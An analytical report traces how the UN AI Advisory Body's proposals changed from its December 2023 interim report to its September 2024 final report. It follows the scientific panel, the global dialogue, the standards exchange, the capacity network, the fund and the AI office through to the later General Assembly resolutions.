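# How the UN AI Advisory Body's proposals changed between its interim report (December 2023) and its final report (September 2024)

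## What did the Advisory Body propose in December 2023, and what in September 2024?

UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of 39 experts, on 26 October 2023 to advise on the international governance of AI. Its interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), appeared on 21 December 2023 and set out seven functions that an international regime for AI should perform. Its final report, also titled *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), followed on 19 September 2024 and made seven recommendations for new bodies and processes. Three days later, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, their agreement on digital cooperation. The interim report put verifying and enforcing rules on AI at the top of its ranked list of functions, while the final report only sketched this work as something a future agency might do.

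### The members and their mandate

The members came from 33 countries and were chosen from more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. Carme Artigas, then Spain's state secretary for digitalisation and AI, and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, co-chaired the group. Its members included Mira Murati of OpenAI, Natasha Crampton of Microsoft, academics such as Virginia Dignum and Abeba Birhane, and Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology, whose office housed the small secretariat. All served in a personal capacity. Both reports include a note that the text represents "a majority consensus" and that no member need endorse every point, so a given sentence is evidence of what most of the 39 members could accept, not of what any particular member or employer believed.

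The Advisory Body's terms of reference, reprinted as Annex B of the final report, called for two documents. The first, due by the end of 2023, was to be a high-level analysis of options. The second, due by 31 August 2024, was to build on feedback to the first, and it "may provide detailed recommendations" on the functions, form and timetable of a new international AI agency. The word "may" made this optional, so the Advisory Body's decision not to recommend an agency was within its mandate. Other clauses encouraged caution by requiring it to avoid duplicating existing forums and to "fully respect" current UN structures and national, regional and industry prerogatives. An agency with power to inspect AI companies would have been hard to reconcile with that last requirement.

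### Tasks first, institutions later

The Advisory Body wrote the interim report in under two months, using a method that suited the deadline. It would first decide what needed doing at the international level, and then which institution should do it. Paragraph 79 calls this approach "form follows function". The report therefore offers no single model for AI governance "at this stage" (paragraph 45) and leaves open whether individual institutions or a network of them would perform the tasks (paragraph 57).

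Before drawing up the list, the members reviewed 11 existing organisations with a technological side, among them the International Atomic Energy Agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). They concluded in paragraph 44 that AI has too many uses and interested parties for an exact copy of any of these organisations to work. They also searched nine current AI initiatives for gaps, including the EU's AI Act, China's interim measures on AI services and the US executive order of 2023.

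The seven institutional functions that came out of this were, in plain words:

1. Assess regularly where AI is heading and what follows from it, much as the IPCC does for climate.
2. Make the rules of different countries work together without being identical (interoperability), and tie them to international norms through a global framework endorsed at the UN.
3. Develop and harmonise standards, safety frameworks and risk management frameworks.
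4. Help people develop and use AI for economic and social benefit, for instance through rules on liability and on testing across borders.
5. Share talent, computing power and data internationally in support of the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the 17 goals that UN member states set for 2030.
6. Monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate the response to emergencies.
7. Secure compliance and accountability on the basis of agreed norms.

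Alongside the functions, the Advisory Body proposed five guiding principles for any new institution. Global Partners Digital, which had followed the process closely, found the same principles in both reports (*The Final Report of HLAB-AI*, 2024).

The Advisory Body somewhat favoured a new institution, although its method implies neutrality. In paragraph 53 of the interim report, it wrote that existing institutions would have to review their roles but that "this is not enough", and that new coordinating and supervisory functions should go to "a new organizational structure". The headline of the United Nations' press release of the same day, *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023), mentioned tasks for "a potential institution". A reader in December 2023 therefore had some reason to expect some kind of supervisory body to follow.

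### The hardness ranking and the timetable

In a chart, the Advisory Body arranged the seven functions by institutional "hardness", from scientific assessment at the bottom to compliance and accountability at the top. It did not define the term, which most naturally refers to how far a function binds governments and companies. A government can ignore a scientific assessment, while compliance and accountability involve someone with the authority to find that a rule has been broken and to act on the finding. This reading fits the middle of the scale less well, because sharing data, computing power and talent ranks as harder than harmonising standards. Sharing computing power is expensive but does not bind anyone to a rule, so the ranking may combine obligation with cost or difficulty.

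The chart also makes function 6 sound weaker than the text does. The text covers monitoring, incident reports and emergency response, but the chart labels the function "reporting and peer review", and peer review normally means that states examine and comment on one another's records. The Advisory Body kept this label when it reprinted the ranking in the final report.

A separate table breaks the functions down into 15 subfunctions, each with a "possible timeframe" for setting it up:

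| Time to set up | Subfunctions |
|---|---|
| 6–12 months | Scientific assessment; horizon scanning; risk classification; inclusive participation; convening and international learning; international coordination |
| 12–24 months | Access to benefits; capacity building; joint research and development; policy harmonisation and norm alignment; standard setting |
| 24–36 months | Norm elaboration |
| More than 36 months | Enforcement; stabilisation and response; monitoring and verification |

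Most of the quick items involve meeting, studying and reporting. The second group needs money or detailed technical agreement. The third contains only norm elaboration, which means bringing governments and others together to decide whether AI needs new agreements, binding or not, and then negotiating them. The last group contains the most demanding ideas in either report. Enforcement includes dispute resolution and liability schemes. Stabilisation and response means a collectively maintained emergency capacity, with "off-switches". Monitoring and verification means schemes to check that the design, deployment and use of AI systems comply with international law.

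The interim report places some tasks under unexpected functions. Paragraph 70 puts enforcement under function 6, the monitoring function, while paragraph 73 puts monitoring and verification under function 7, together with norm elaboration. As a result, part of function 7, the "hardest" one, would arrive before any of function 6. This order makes sense because nobody can verify compliance with rules that do not yet exist.

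The timetable is weak as a forecast, because the Advisory Body did not explain how it reached the estimates or name a starting date. Counted from publication, the 36-month mark falls in December 2026. The timetable is better evidence of intentions. In December 2023 the Advisory Body expected verification, emergency response and enforcement to come last, but it did include them in the schedule.

### The consultation of 2024

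The interim report closed with questions for the public, including whether the functions reflected what global governance can and should do, and which structures would best allow a new institution or set of institutions to carry out those functions. Written answers were due by 31 March 2024.

According to paragraph 2 of the final report, the Advisory Body then held 18 "deep dives", expert sessions on a single subject, with more than 500 participants. It received over 250 written submissions from more than 150 organisations and 100 individuals. About 350 experts answered a survey on risks and about 120 a survey on opportunities. Members also took part in more than 40 consultations and briefings with governments, UN entities and others, and met in person in New York, Geneva and Singapore. The reported number of deep dives varies slightly. Annex D of the final report gives 19, and the UN High-level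 Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a draft slide presentation with the same title as the report, gives 16 on one slide and 18 on another. The United Nations' *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024) puts the number of participants in the whole consultation at more than 2,000.

The most structured part of the consultation was organised around the effects and uses of AI. Its 19 sessions, listed in Annex D, ran from 29 March to 24 May 2024 and covered subjects such as education, children, agriculture, health, gender, data and standards. Three were on peace and security. None had international institutions or the verification of AI rules as its stated subject, so there was no session on which institution should do what, the question the interim report had postponed. One of the Advisory Body's five working groups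 did deal with international institutions, and the engagements in Annex C include a Royal Society workshop on international AI governance.

The surveys have a similar limit. The risk survey ran from 13 to 25 May 2024 and drew 348 respondents from 68 countries. The Envoy's office invited people from its own and the Advisory Body's networks, including participants in the deep dives, and then added others through referrals and outreach to regions with few respondents. Half of the respondents were nationals of the UN's Western European and Others Group, which includes the United States. Respondents rated how fast they expected AI to change and how much they worried about 14 kinds of harm. About seven in ten were concerned or very concerned that harms would grow substantially more serious or widespread within 18 months. The results are useful evidence of what a well-connected group of experts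 feared, but the respondents were not a random sample of experts, and they rated risks rather than institutions to deal with them.

The opportunity survey asked only about possible positive effects of AI. It ran from 9 to 21 August 2024, ending ten days before the final report was due under the terms of reference, so it can hardly have influenced the recommendations much.

The Advisory Body reported in paragraph 49 that the feedback "largely confirmed" the need for the functions and included requests for more on data. In paragraph 50, it made an exception for the harder functions.

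### The seven recommendations

In the interim report, the Advisory Body asked what an international regime for AI would have to do. In paragraph 82 of the final report, it turned instead to "the priority gaps for the near term", which it sorted into gaps of representation, coordination and implementation. Its main evidence for the representation gap was a count of how many countries had joined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, such as the AI principles of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, and the Bletchley Declaration from the 2023 AI summit in Britain. Seven countries had joined all of the initiatives and 118 had joined none.

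The seven recommendations come under four headings. For "common understanding", the Advisory Body proposed an international scientific panel on AI that would report annually on capabilities, opportunities and risks. For "common ground", it proposed a policy dialogue on AI governance that would meet twice a year on the margins of existing UN meetings, and an AI standards exchange that would keep a register of definitions and standards and find what is missing. For "common benefits", it proposed a network of centres for developing AI capacity, a global fund for AI, and a global framework for AI training data. For "coherent effort", it proposed a small AI office in the UN Secretariat, reporting to the Secretary-General, to support the other six proposals.

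None of the seven would have the power to verify what a state or company does, or to enforce a rule against it. The Advisory Body wrote in paragraph 8 that it had considered recommending an international agency for AI but was "not recommending this action currently".

The interim report's seven functions and the final report's seven recommendations do not match one to one. Functions 1 to 3 each have a recognisable successor among the recommendations. Functions 4 and 5 together led to three recommendations, one of which also responded to demand for more on data governance. Functions 6 and 7 have no recommendation of their own, although parts of them appear elsewhere. The remaining recommendation, an AI office, corresponds to none of the functions and is meant to support the other six. The numbers in brackets below are paragraph numbers in the two reports.

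| Function in the interim report | What it became in the final report |
|---|---|
| 1. Assess AI's direction and implications (59–61) | International scientific panel on AI (91–100) |
| 2. Interoperability and grounding in norms (62) | Twice-yearly policy dialogue on AI governance (103–110) |
| 3. Standards, safety and risk frameworks (63–65) | AI standards exchange (111–123) |
| 4. Development and use of AI for economic and social benefit (66) | No single successor; parts went into the capacity network, fund and data framework (146–177) |
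| 5. Shared talent, computing power and data for the SDGs (67–69) | Capacity development network, global fund and data framework (146–177) |
| 6. Monitoring, incident reports, emergency response (70–72) | No recommendation of its own; voluntary sharing of incidents within the policy dialogue (recommendation 2) |
| 7. Compliance and accountability (73–74) | No recommendation of its own; verification and accountability among the possible tasks of a future agency (209) |
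| No corresponding function | AI office in the UN Secretariat (181–189) |

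## How did the proposals on science, policy coordination and standards change?

The final report's proposals on scientific assessment, policy coordination and standards cover the same subjects as functions 1 to 3 of the interim report, but the measures are weaker. The scientific proposal no longer included access to company information or ratings of AI models. The policy proposal no longer included a global framework that might have needed an international agreement. On standards, the Advisory Body first wanted the UN to help develop them, but later wanted it only to list and discuss them. UN member states have since created the scientific panel and the policy dialogue, and narrowed both further.

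### What happened to the scientific assessment

In its interim report, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI observed that no institution had the authority to make independent assessments of where AI was heading (paragraph 59). It proposed that experts should inform policymakers, "say every six months" (paragraph 60). Their work "should include arrangements with companies on access to information" for research and for horizon scanning (looking for early signs of new risks). The Advisory Body also proposed a global observatory to coordinate research on AI's effects on society, including labour, education, public health, and peace and security (paragraph 61).

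The interim report's table of subfunctions splits this work into three parts. "Scientific assessment" is a public review of AI policies, whereas paragraph 60 describes a study of the technology. Horizon scanning is a report on risks that cross borders. Under "risk classification", experts would place "existing and upcoming AI models" on a scale from "untenable" through high and medium to low or no risk.

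Classification was the boldest of these ideas. Even without legal force, an "untenable" rating from a UN body would have pressured governments to keep a model off the market. Classification also depended on companies giving access to their models, because outsiders know little about a model before its release. The Advisory Body had noted in paragraph 34 that researchers and governance bodies struggle to get information about proprietary data and models.

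In recommendation 1 of the final report, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI instead proposed an independent panel of volunteers. Its annual report would show where scientists agree and where they need more research. The panel would also publish quarterly digests on how AI could help with the SDGs, and ad hoc reports on emerging issues such as new risks. Paragraph 99 suggests 30 to 50 members, perhaps two in-person plenary meetings a year, and an initial period of three to five years. The panel would gather and explain the work of others, and "would not necessarily conduct its own research" (paragraph 96).

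In the final report, access to company information is only an aspiration. In paragraph 89 the Advisory Body wanted to correct the imbalance of information between AI companies and the rest of the world, "including via information-sharing". In paragraph 95 it hoped that a panel at the UN could pool knowledge from companies "that may not otherwise engage". Box 9, on open and closed AI systems, calls the disclosure of data "essential" for understanding how a model performs, and gives the panel the job of coordinating work on degrees of openness. None of these passages specifies what a company would hand over, to whom or on what terms. The interim report did not specify this either, but it included arrangements for access in the function itself, while the panel's mandate in recommendation 1 of the final report omits them.

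The final report drops the interim report's proposed classification of models. The closest replacements are two items in box 15, which lists early tasks for the proposed AI office: a "global governance risk taxonomy" and a discussion of "risk thresholds and safety frameworks across jurisdictions" in the policy dialogue. The taxonomy would sort kinds of risk, and the discussion would cover where different governments set their thresholds, so neither would classify individual models. The Advisory Body did not explain the omission. It wrote in paragraph 20 that a complete list of AI risks for all time would be "a fool's errand" and that it is more useful to look at who is vulnerable, but it had made the same argument in paragraph 30 of the interim report, which also proposed the classification.

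There is a practical case for dropping the ratings, since volunteers who meet in person twice a year could hardly test every important model, and the risk from a general-purpose model depends heavily on who uses it and for what. The slower reporting schedule is harder to defend, because the Advisory Body expected its own survey of AI governance to be out of date "within months" (paragraph 58), and 74 per cent of the experts in its risk survey expected technical change to speed up over the following 18 months. Ad hoc reports would fill part of the gap between annual reports, but the quarterly digests would not, because they are about AI's benefits for the SDGs.

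### The panel that governments created

In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, UN member states committed to a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI governance. Under paragraph 56, reproduced in ITU's *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity*, the panel is to make evidence-based assessments of impacts, risks and opportunities. Paragraph 57 left the details to later negotiations.

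Leila Minkara, on a page of the United Nations Information Center in Washington, calls the panel "the direct product" of an Advisory Body recommendation. This is hard to confirm because governments adopted the Compact three days after the final report came out, too late for the published text to have shaped a negotiated document. Paragraph 63 of the Compact mentions the Advisory Body's proposal for a global fund, so governments did know of the recommendations in advance. Influence is therefore plausible, but only through drafts, briefings or the interim report.

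The negotiations on the details began on 17 January 2025, according to the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*, and had reached a fifth reading of the draft by 12 May. Spain and Costa Rica led them. On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted the outcome, resolution 79/325, without a vote. The terms in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) compare with the Advisory Body's proposal as follows:

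| | Advisory Body's proposal (2024) | Resolution 79/325 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 30–50 volunteers, in a personal capacity | 40, in a personal capacity |
| Selection | Nominations by states and by candidates themselves | Open call; the Secretary-General recommends and the General Assembly appoints |
| Duration | 3–5 years at first; the Secretary-General reviews any extension | Three-year terms; the General Assembly may decide on continuation at its review of the Compact |
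| Main report | Annual, on capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties | Annual, on existing research into opportunities, risks and impacts |
| Other output | Quarterly SDG digests; ad hoc reports on emerging issues | Thematic briefs as the panel sees fit; updates to the General Assembly up to twice a year |
| Military AI | No stated exclusion | Excluded |

The panel's size and annual report closely match the proposal. The quarterly digests and ad hoc reports have been reduced to optional briefs. The updates to the General Assembly come closest to the interim report's six-monthly schedule, but their purpose is to let the co-chairs hear governments' views, not to provide new assessments.

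The UN General Assembly also required the annual report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". That makes ratings like the interim report's hard to include, because calling a model "untenable" comes close to telling governments what to do about it. The resolution also doesn't set up any arrangement between the panel and companies. The panel's task is to analyse existing research, which in practice includes whatever companies choose to publish.

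By leaving out military AI, the resolution drops much of the interim report's focus on peace and security. The final report had already moved in this direction by suggesting that the panel look closely at fields such as health care, energy and agriculture (paragraph 94). However, the resolution is stricter on independence than the Advisory Body's proposal. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and must keep doing so once appointed. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff may not serve.

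The General Assembly's role in appointments gave governments a chance to object. The Secretary-General proposed 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. On 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote, and the Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* lists the United States and Paraguay as the two votes against. The American representative called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine abstained and objected to the expert Russia had nominated, citing his links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank.

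The American vote did not stop the panel, but it makes the loss of company access matter more. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are American companies, and without agreed access to their information, the panel must rely on their goodwill while the US government opposes the panel's existence. At the same meeting, Britain's representative urged the panel's members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. The resolution includes no such procedures, although the credibility of a scientific panel depends on them.

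Under the resolution, the panel presents its report at each annual dialogue. With a dialogue planned for Geneva in July 2026, the members had about five months from their appointment to prepare a first report. That schedule favours summarising published work over producing anything new.

### From a global framework to a policy dialogue

The title of function 2 in the interim report includes a "Global AI Governance Framework endorsed in a universal setting (UN)". According to paragraph 62, such a framework could guide policy, close gaps between countries and between the public and private sectors, and clarify the norms under which various organisations should operate. It could also spread good practices, such as studies by AI developers of how their systems affect human rights. The Advisory Body added that this might need an international agreement, and in the same paragraph suggested a body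 that "harmonises policies" and "supports implementation".

The dialogue in recommendation 2 of the final report would do less. At its twice-yearly meetings, governments and others would share good practices, seek common understandings that help their rules work together, discuss the panel's reports, and voluntarily report serious AI incidents. The recommendation keeps two of the interim report's subfunctions in this area unchanged, inclusive participation and regular meetings. Coordination between existing bodies becomes "soft coordination" (paragraph 107). The plan to align countries' laws, standards and methods has no clear replacement, and recommendation 2 mentions neither a framework nor an agreement.

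The Advisory Body's reason, given in paragraph 105, was that governing every aspect of AI globally would be "impossible and undesirable" because states have diverging interests and priorities. This is a reasonable objection to a world government for AI, but paragraph 62 of the interim report had asked only for compatible rules and common norms, and paragraph 40 had accepted that different approaches to regulation should coexist.

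The final report is more specific about how the meetings would work. Paragraph 108 divides each session between national approaches and contributions from companies and civil society. One of the two annual meetings could focus on opportunities and the other on risks. Workshops could cover harder subjects, such as the limits of open-source approaches for the most advanced AI and the use of competition law against concentrated power. The same paragraph suggests meeting in the global South as well as in New York and Geneva.

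### Did the coordination of norms lose ground?

Soon after the final report was published, Global Partners Digital, a group that works on digital policy and human rights, criticised it for replacing "normative coordination" with international cooperation. Normative coordination means bringing countries' rules into line with shared norms, and the group thought the interim report was right to treat it as critical in functions 2 and 3. The group also argued that the Advisory Body had abandoned its method of "form follows function". It called the result closer to a "plug-in" than to the ambitious intervention promised in the interim report, and warned that mechanisms which only fill gaps could become irrelevant in a crowded field.

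The criticism of the method is largely right. In box 16 the Advisory Body still recommended looking at functions before institutions. But its chart of the recommendations lists the gaps in representation, coordination and implementation that each one addresses, and leaves out the functions. The chart does not show which body would align countries' policies, because the Advisory Body had stopped asking that question.

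Against this stands the final report's case for a forum that includes everyone. That case rests mainly on the count of countries in seven AI initiatives outside the UN. The Advisory Body had sampled the OECD and G20 principles of 2019, a 2022 declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention, a 2023 statement by G7 ministers, and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits. The 118 countries that had joined none of them (paragraphs 64 and 103) are very unevenly spread:

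| UN regional group | Countries in none of the seven initiatives |
|---|---|
| African | 48 of 54 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 of 54 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 of 33 |
| Eastern European | 1 of 23 |
| Western European and Others | 0 of 29 |

The companion figure, that seven countries had joined all seven initiatives, is weaker evidence. The sample includes a G7 statement, so only the G7's seven members could have joined every initiative.

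The figure of 118 avoids this problem, but it measures something narrower than exclusion from AI governance. The sample leaves out regional initiatives, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the two General Assembly resolutions on AI of 2024. It also does not count a country as involved merely because it belongs to the European Union or the African Union. Some of the sampled initiatives, including the OECD principles, accept new adherents, so a few of the 118 may have chosen not to join. The Advisory Body acknowledged this in a footnote but answered that such openness might not bring wide representation quickly enough. The AI summits support its argument for a permanent forum. As the Advisory Body pointed out, Brazil, China and Ireland signed up at Bletchley but did not endorse the ministers' statement at Seoul six months later.

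Even so, the 118 countries are a reason to work through the UN, but they don't justify choosing a dialogue over a framework, since a framework endorsed at the UN would have included them just as well. It could also have given them rules to cite when dealing with richer countries and companies. A better argument for the dialogue is that regular meetings may lead to shared rules. In paragraph 107 the Advisory Body wrote that inclusive dialogue "can foster new norms, customary law and agreements". That is possible, but the interim report had made coordinating norms an assigned task, whereas in the final report it is only a hoped-for result of meetings.

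### The Global Dialogue in practice

The Compact follows the final report's language on this point. Paragraph 55 of the text on the ITU page commits governments to support compatible approaches "through sharing best practices and promoting common understanding", and does not mention harmonising policies. While governments were negotiating the details, Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) raised serious concerns about whether the panel and the dialogue would be transparent, effective and based on human rights.

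The General Assembly then cut the meetings from two a year to one, lasting at most two days. They alternate between Geneva and New York, leaving out the locations in the global South that the Advisory Body had suggested. Delegates from many of the 118 countries may need travel funding to attend, which the General Assembly only encouraged donors to provide. The secretariat must work "within existing resources". Four UN bodies and offices, including the ITU and UNESCO, share its work, according to Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*.

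The dialogue's agenda covers safe and trustworthy AI, capacity gaps, social and ethical effects, compatible governance, human rights, transparency and human oversight, and open-source software, data and models. It leaves out the voluntary sharing of incidents. Military AI is outside the mandate, although a footnote to the Advisory Body's proposal for the dialogue had named the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs as a possible contributor on military systems.

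IISD's *UN Drives Global Cooperation on AI Governance* reports that the Dialogue formally opened on 25 September 2025. El Salvador and Estonia became co-chairs for its first full meeting, which the resolution scheduled alongside the ITU's AI for Good summit in Geneva in 2026. Each meeting ends with a summary by the co-chairs, so governments do not have to agree on a text. This makes it easier for states with opposing views to take part, but the summary does not commit the other governments.

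Under the resolution, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in New York in 2027, are to consult governments afterwards "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. This is the closest remaining equivalent to the Global AI Governance Framework. Agreement could give governments a common agenda, but not common rules. The result will feed into the review of the Compact during the General Assembly session that begins in September 2027. That review may also decide whether the Dialogue continues.

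### From developing standards to listing them

Function 3 of the interim report was to "develop and harmonize standards, safety, and risk management frameworks". Technical standards specify how to build or test a system. The Advisory Body also wanted "socio-technical" standards, which account for a system's effects on people and society, and it gave the UN a "critical role" in developing them (paragraph 63). It suggested linking the new national AI safety institutes (paragraph 64) and setting global measures of AI's electricity and water use (paragraph 65).

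By September 2024 the Advisory Body saw the problem differently. The number of AI standards from four leading international organisations had risen from 3 in 2018 to 117 by mid-2024. Many of these standards addressed narrow questions, and common terms such as fairness, safety and transparency had no agreed definitions (paragraph 113). Businesses complained in the consultation that inconsistent standards raised their costs (paragraph 116). The Advisory Body concluded that the UN should not add to the "proliferation of standards" but could serve as a "clearing house" (paragraph 117).

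The exchange in recommendation 3 would bring together standards organisations, companies, civil society and members of the scientific panel. They would keep a register and debate existing standards and how standards are created. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the ISO and the IEC working jointly, and the engineers' association IEEE, which all write standards, could hold a first summit, followed by yearly meetings (paragraph 121).

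The UN's proposed role in standards shrank less than the change of verbs suggests. The interim report's table had already described standard setting as building consensus with national standards bodies. The ITU, a UN agency, already writes AI standards, so in practice the limit applies to any new standard-setter. In paragraph 123, the Advisory Body also described the UN's role as a forum for "discussing and agreeing on standards", which goes a little beyond keeping a register.

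The final report moved or dropped some parts of function 3. Risk thresholds and safety frameworks became a topic for the policy dialogue. Box 10 lists harmonising the work of AI safety institutes as an aim of the institutes themselves, with no UN network to connect them. The Advisory Body still noted in paragraph 115 that few agreed standards cover AI's energy consumption, but it no longer proposed that anyone write them, and the standards exchange could record the gap without filling it.

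A register is a sensible remedy for the gap in definitions, because engineers and regulators cannot compare tests of "fairness" until they know what each test measures. It is a weaker remedy for conflicts of values, because a company may choose the least demanding of several listed standards, and the exchange would have no power to object.

Governments gave this proposal less support than they gave the panel or the dialogue. In paragraph 58 of the Compact, according to the ITU page, they call on standards organisations to work together on compatible standards that uphold safety, reliability, sustainability and human rights. Neither the Compact's section on AI nor resolution 79/325 creates an exchange. The standards organisations can build a shared register without the General Assembly's permission, so the proposal depends mainly on their willingness to cooperate.

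## Where did the capacity network, the global fund, the data framework and the AI office come from?

The capacity network and the global fund grew out of functions 4 and 5 of the interim report, which were about helping people develop and use AI. The Advisory Body added the data framework after complaints in the consultation, and it proposed the AI office in place of the more powerful structure it had wanted in December 2023. A network of training centres now exists, and so does a UN digital office with a wider remit than AI. The fund has a target of $3 billion but seems to have no money. Governments did not adopt the data framework in the form the Advisory Body proposed.

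### Help for developers and shared resources

Under function 4, paragraph 66 of the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence's *Interim Report* (2023) lists what developers need before their systems can reach users, especially in the global South. Some needs are technical, such as standards for labelling and testing data, and protocols that let a start-up test its product in several countries. Others are help with building a business, ways to settle disputes, and liability rules. Without shared liability rules, a company that sells a diagnostic tool in five countries may face different rules in each on who pays when the tool misses a tumour.

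Under Function 5 (paragraphs 67–69), one or more new mechanisms would give academics, social entrepreneurs and civil society groups access to data, computing power, talent and open-source models for work on the SDGs. The main precedent was CERN, the European physics laboratory, where countries pool money and researchers and share equipment. The Advisory Body also wanted technology companies to promise publicly to use AI for the greater good.

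Most of this reached the final report in some form:

| Element of functions 4 and 5 | Place in the final report |
|---|---|
| Computing power, data and training for researchers and entrepreneurs | Capacity network and global fund |
| Training for public officials | Capacity network |
| Shared open-source models | A repository of AI models, paid for by the fund |
| Protocols for exchanging data across borders | Model agreements in the data framework |
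| Standards for data labelling and testing | Partly the standards exchange; the fund would also pay for testing tools |
| Liability rules and dispute resolution | No recommendation |
| Public promises by companies | No recommendation |

The Advisory Body did not explain why it dropped liability. The most likely reason is that the interim report treated liability as a service to developers in function 4 but as a form of enforcement in the table of subfunctions, so the Advisory Body dropped the service when it set enforcement aside. The final report keeps only a footnote on the policy dialogue, which suggests a debate on whether every AI system should be traceable to someone who can take legal responsibility for it.

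This omission hurts the developers whom function 4 was meant to help. A small company might get cheap computing time through the new network but still not know what it would owe a customer in another country.

### How the network would work

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI bases its case for sharing computing power on the claim that none of the world's top 100 computing clusters capable of training large AI models is in a developing country (paragraph 134). According to a footnote, most of the clusters on the underlying list lack the graphics processing units (GPUs) that advanced AI needs, which weakens the claim somewhat. Another footnote gives the example of a company in the global South that spent $70 million on a single three-month training run and would have paid many times less if it had owned the chips instead of renting them.

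Recommendation 4 would link UN-affiliated centres, ideally with at least one or two in each region (paragraph 151). A research team without powerful computers of its own could train or adapt a model on a machine elsewhere in the network. The centres would also run online courses, train public officials, offer fellowships at universities and companies, and host "sandboxes", controlled settings where developers can test a system. One centre might lead on a type of training while another hosts a computing cluster. The AI office would connect the centres and help broker access to computers (paragraph 154). A Swiss initiative, the International Computation and AI Network, could help start the network.

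The plan depends on centres having spare capacity to share. Paragraph 136 states that expensive computers can lie idle or soon become outdated, so centres could lend out unused time. But it also states that different kinds of hardware do not work together easily and that urgent jobs, such as weather forecasts, must keep priority. Paragraph 154 lists new ways of linking hardware as a research topic for the centres, so the network would depend partly on techniques that its members still had to develop.

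The Advisory Body kept the comparison with CERN but now wanted a "distributed-CERN" (paragraph 152) that would stimulate national and regional capabilities without concentrating hardware, talent and data in one place (paragraph 153). This spreads the benefits more widely but gives up much of a central facility's advantage of scale. Such a network suits researchers who want to adapt an existing model to a local language, but not a group of countries that wants to build a rival to the most advanced commercial models.

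Global Partners Digital argued that the UN should build its capacity to monitor risks and harmonise standards before it makes AI easier to obtain. The Advisory Body instead proposed doing both together, with risk assessment and safety testing built into the training infrastructure (paragraph 148). This is reasonable for the small models that the network would mostly support, and waiting for harmonised standards could have delayed the training of public officials who might help to write them.

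### A fund to put a floor under the AI divide

The interim report did not propose a fund, although the Advisory Body ended it by asking what kind of financing the functions would need. In recommendation 5 of the final report, it proposed a global fund that would take money and gifts in kind, such as computing time, from governments and companies. The fund would pass these on, partly through the capacity network, to support shared computing, testing tools, data sets, research and the repository of models. Its independent board would include governments, companies, philanthropists, civil society and UN agencies (paragraph 165).

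Its aim was to "put a floor under the AI divide", meaning that every country should have some minimum capacity. According to paragraph 159, the intention is not to guarantee computing power that even the richest countries and companies struggle to get. Box 13 instead describes a shared facility for small and medium-sized models, such as ones that train farmers in their own language. Users would pay reasonable fees towards its upkeep.

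The Advisory Body put the cost at $350 million to $1 billion a year, including in-kind contributions (box 8). It called the estimate indicative and did not show how it reached these figures. The company in the footnote paid $70 million for a training run on rented chips. At that price, $350 million would cover five runs a year and nothing else. Buying shared machines would provide more computing for the same money, which is consistent with the facility described in box 13.

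Raising even that much would be hard. Box 8 describes the UN's Joint SDG Fund, which collected $57.7 million in 2023, about a sixth of the lower estimate. Companies had given it $83,155 in total since 2017, and nothing in 2023 or in 2024 up to the time of writing. The Advisory Body used these figures to show that no existing fund was big enough for the task. They also suggest that companies may not pay for a new one.

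### From the proposal to a $3 billion target

In the Global Digital Compact, governments asked the Secretary-General to develop voluntary financing options that took the proposed fund into account, according to the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*. The request did not commit anyone to creating a fund or contributing to one.

Guterres replied in July 2025 with the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). The report sorts countries into five tiers, from tier 0, "AI nascent", to tier 4, "AI developers". A tier 0 country typically has few experts, little computing power, unreliable electricity and no national AI strategy. The fund would concentrate on tier 0 and, where appropriate, tier 1. It would pay for a minimum level of skills, computing power, data and models, and help each country write a strategy and work with others.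 It could close once it had met its goals.

Guterres suggested an initial commitment of $1 billion to $3 billion to move a group of countries up from tier 0 over two to four years (paragraph 40). The Advisory Body's estimate, which was for a different period, comes to between $700 million and $4 billion over two to four years, so Guterres's figure is not the large increase it appears to be. The main difference is that the Advisory Body had counted gifts in kind, whereas Guterres proposed a separate scheme to match those with countries' needs, so he was probably asking for more cash.

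Guterres also had to show that other donors would not meet the need. A summit on AI in Africa had resolved in early 2025 to establish a $60 billion fund for the continent. He calculated that even if that fund reached all 54 African countries, recent announcements might leave out 48 vulnerable states elsewhere (paragraph 31). He added that several of the announcements did not clearly identify a source of money, which is now also true of his own fund.

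He suggested several ways to raise the money. Large technology platforms could donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of relevant transactions. Donor countries could back bonds with long-term pledges, as they have done for vaccines, to make the money available early. Creditors could cancel a country's debts if it invested the savings in AI capacity.

Under the first idea, companies would have to include $2 trillion of transactions to raise $1 billion at the higher rate, or $10 trillion at the lower rate. Guterres cited a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. That total took almost two decades to raise and is still less than his upper figure. His own proposal relies on donations, so the Joint SDG Fund's receipts are a better guide to what companies give voluntarily.

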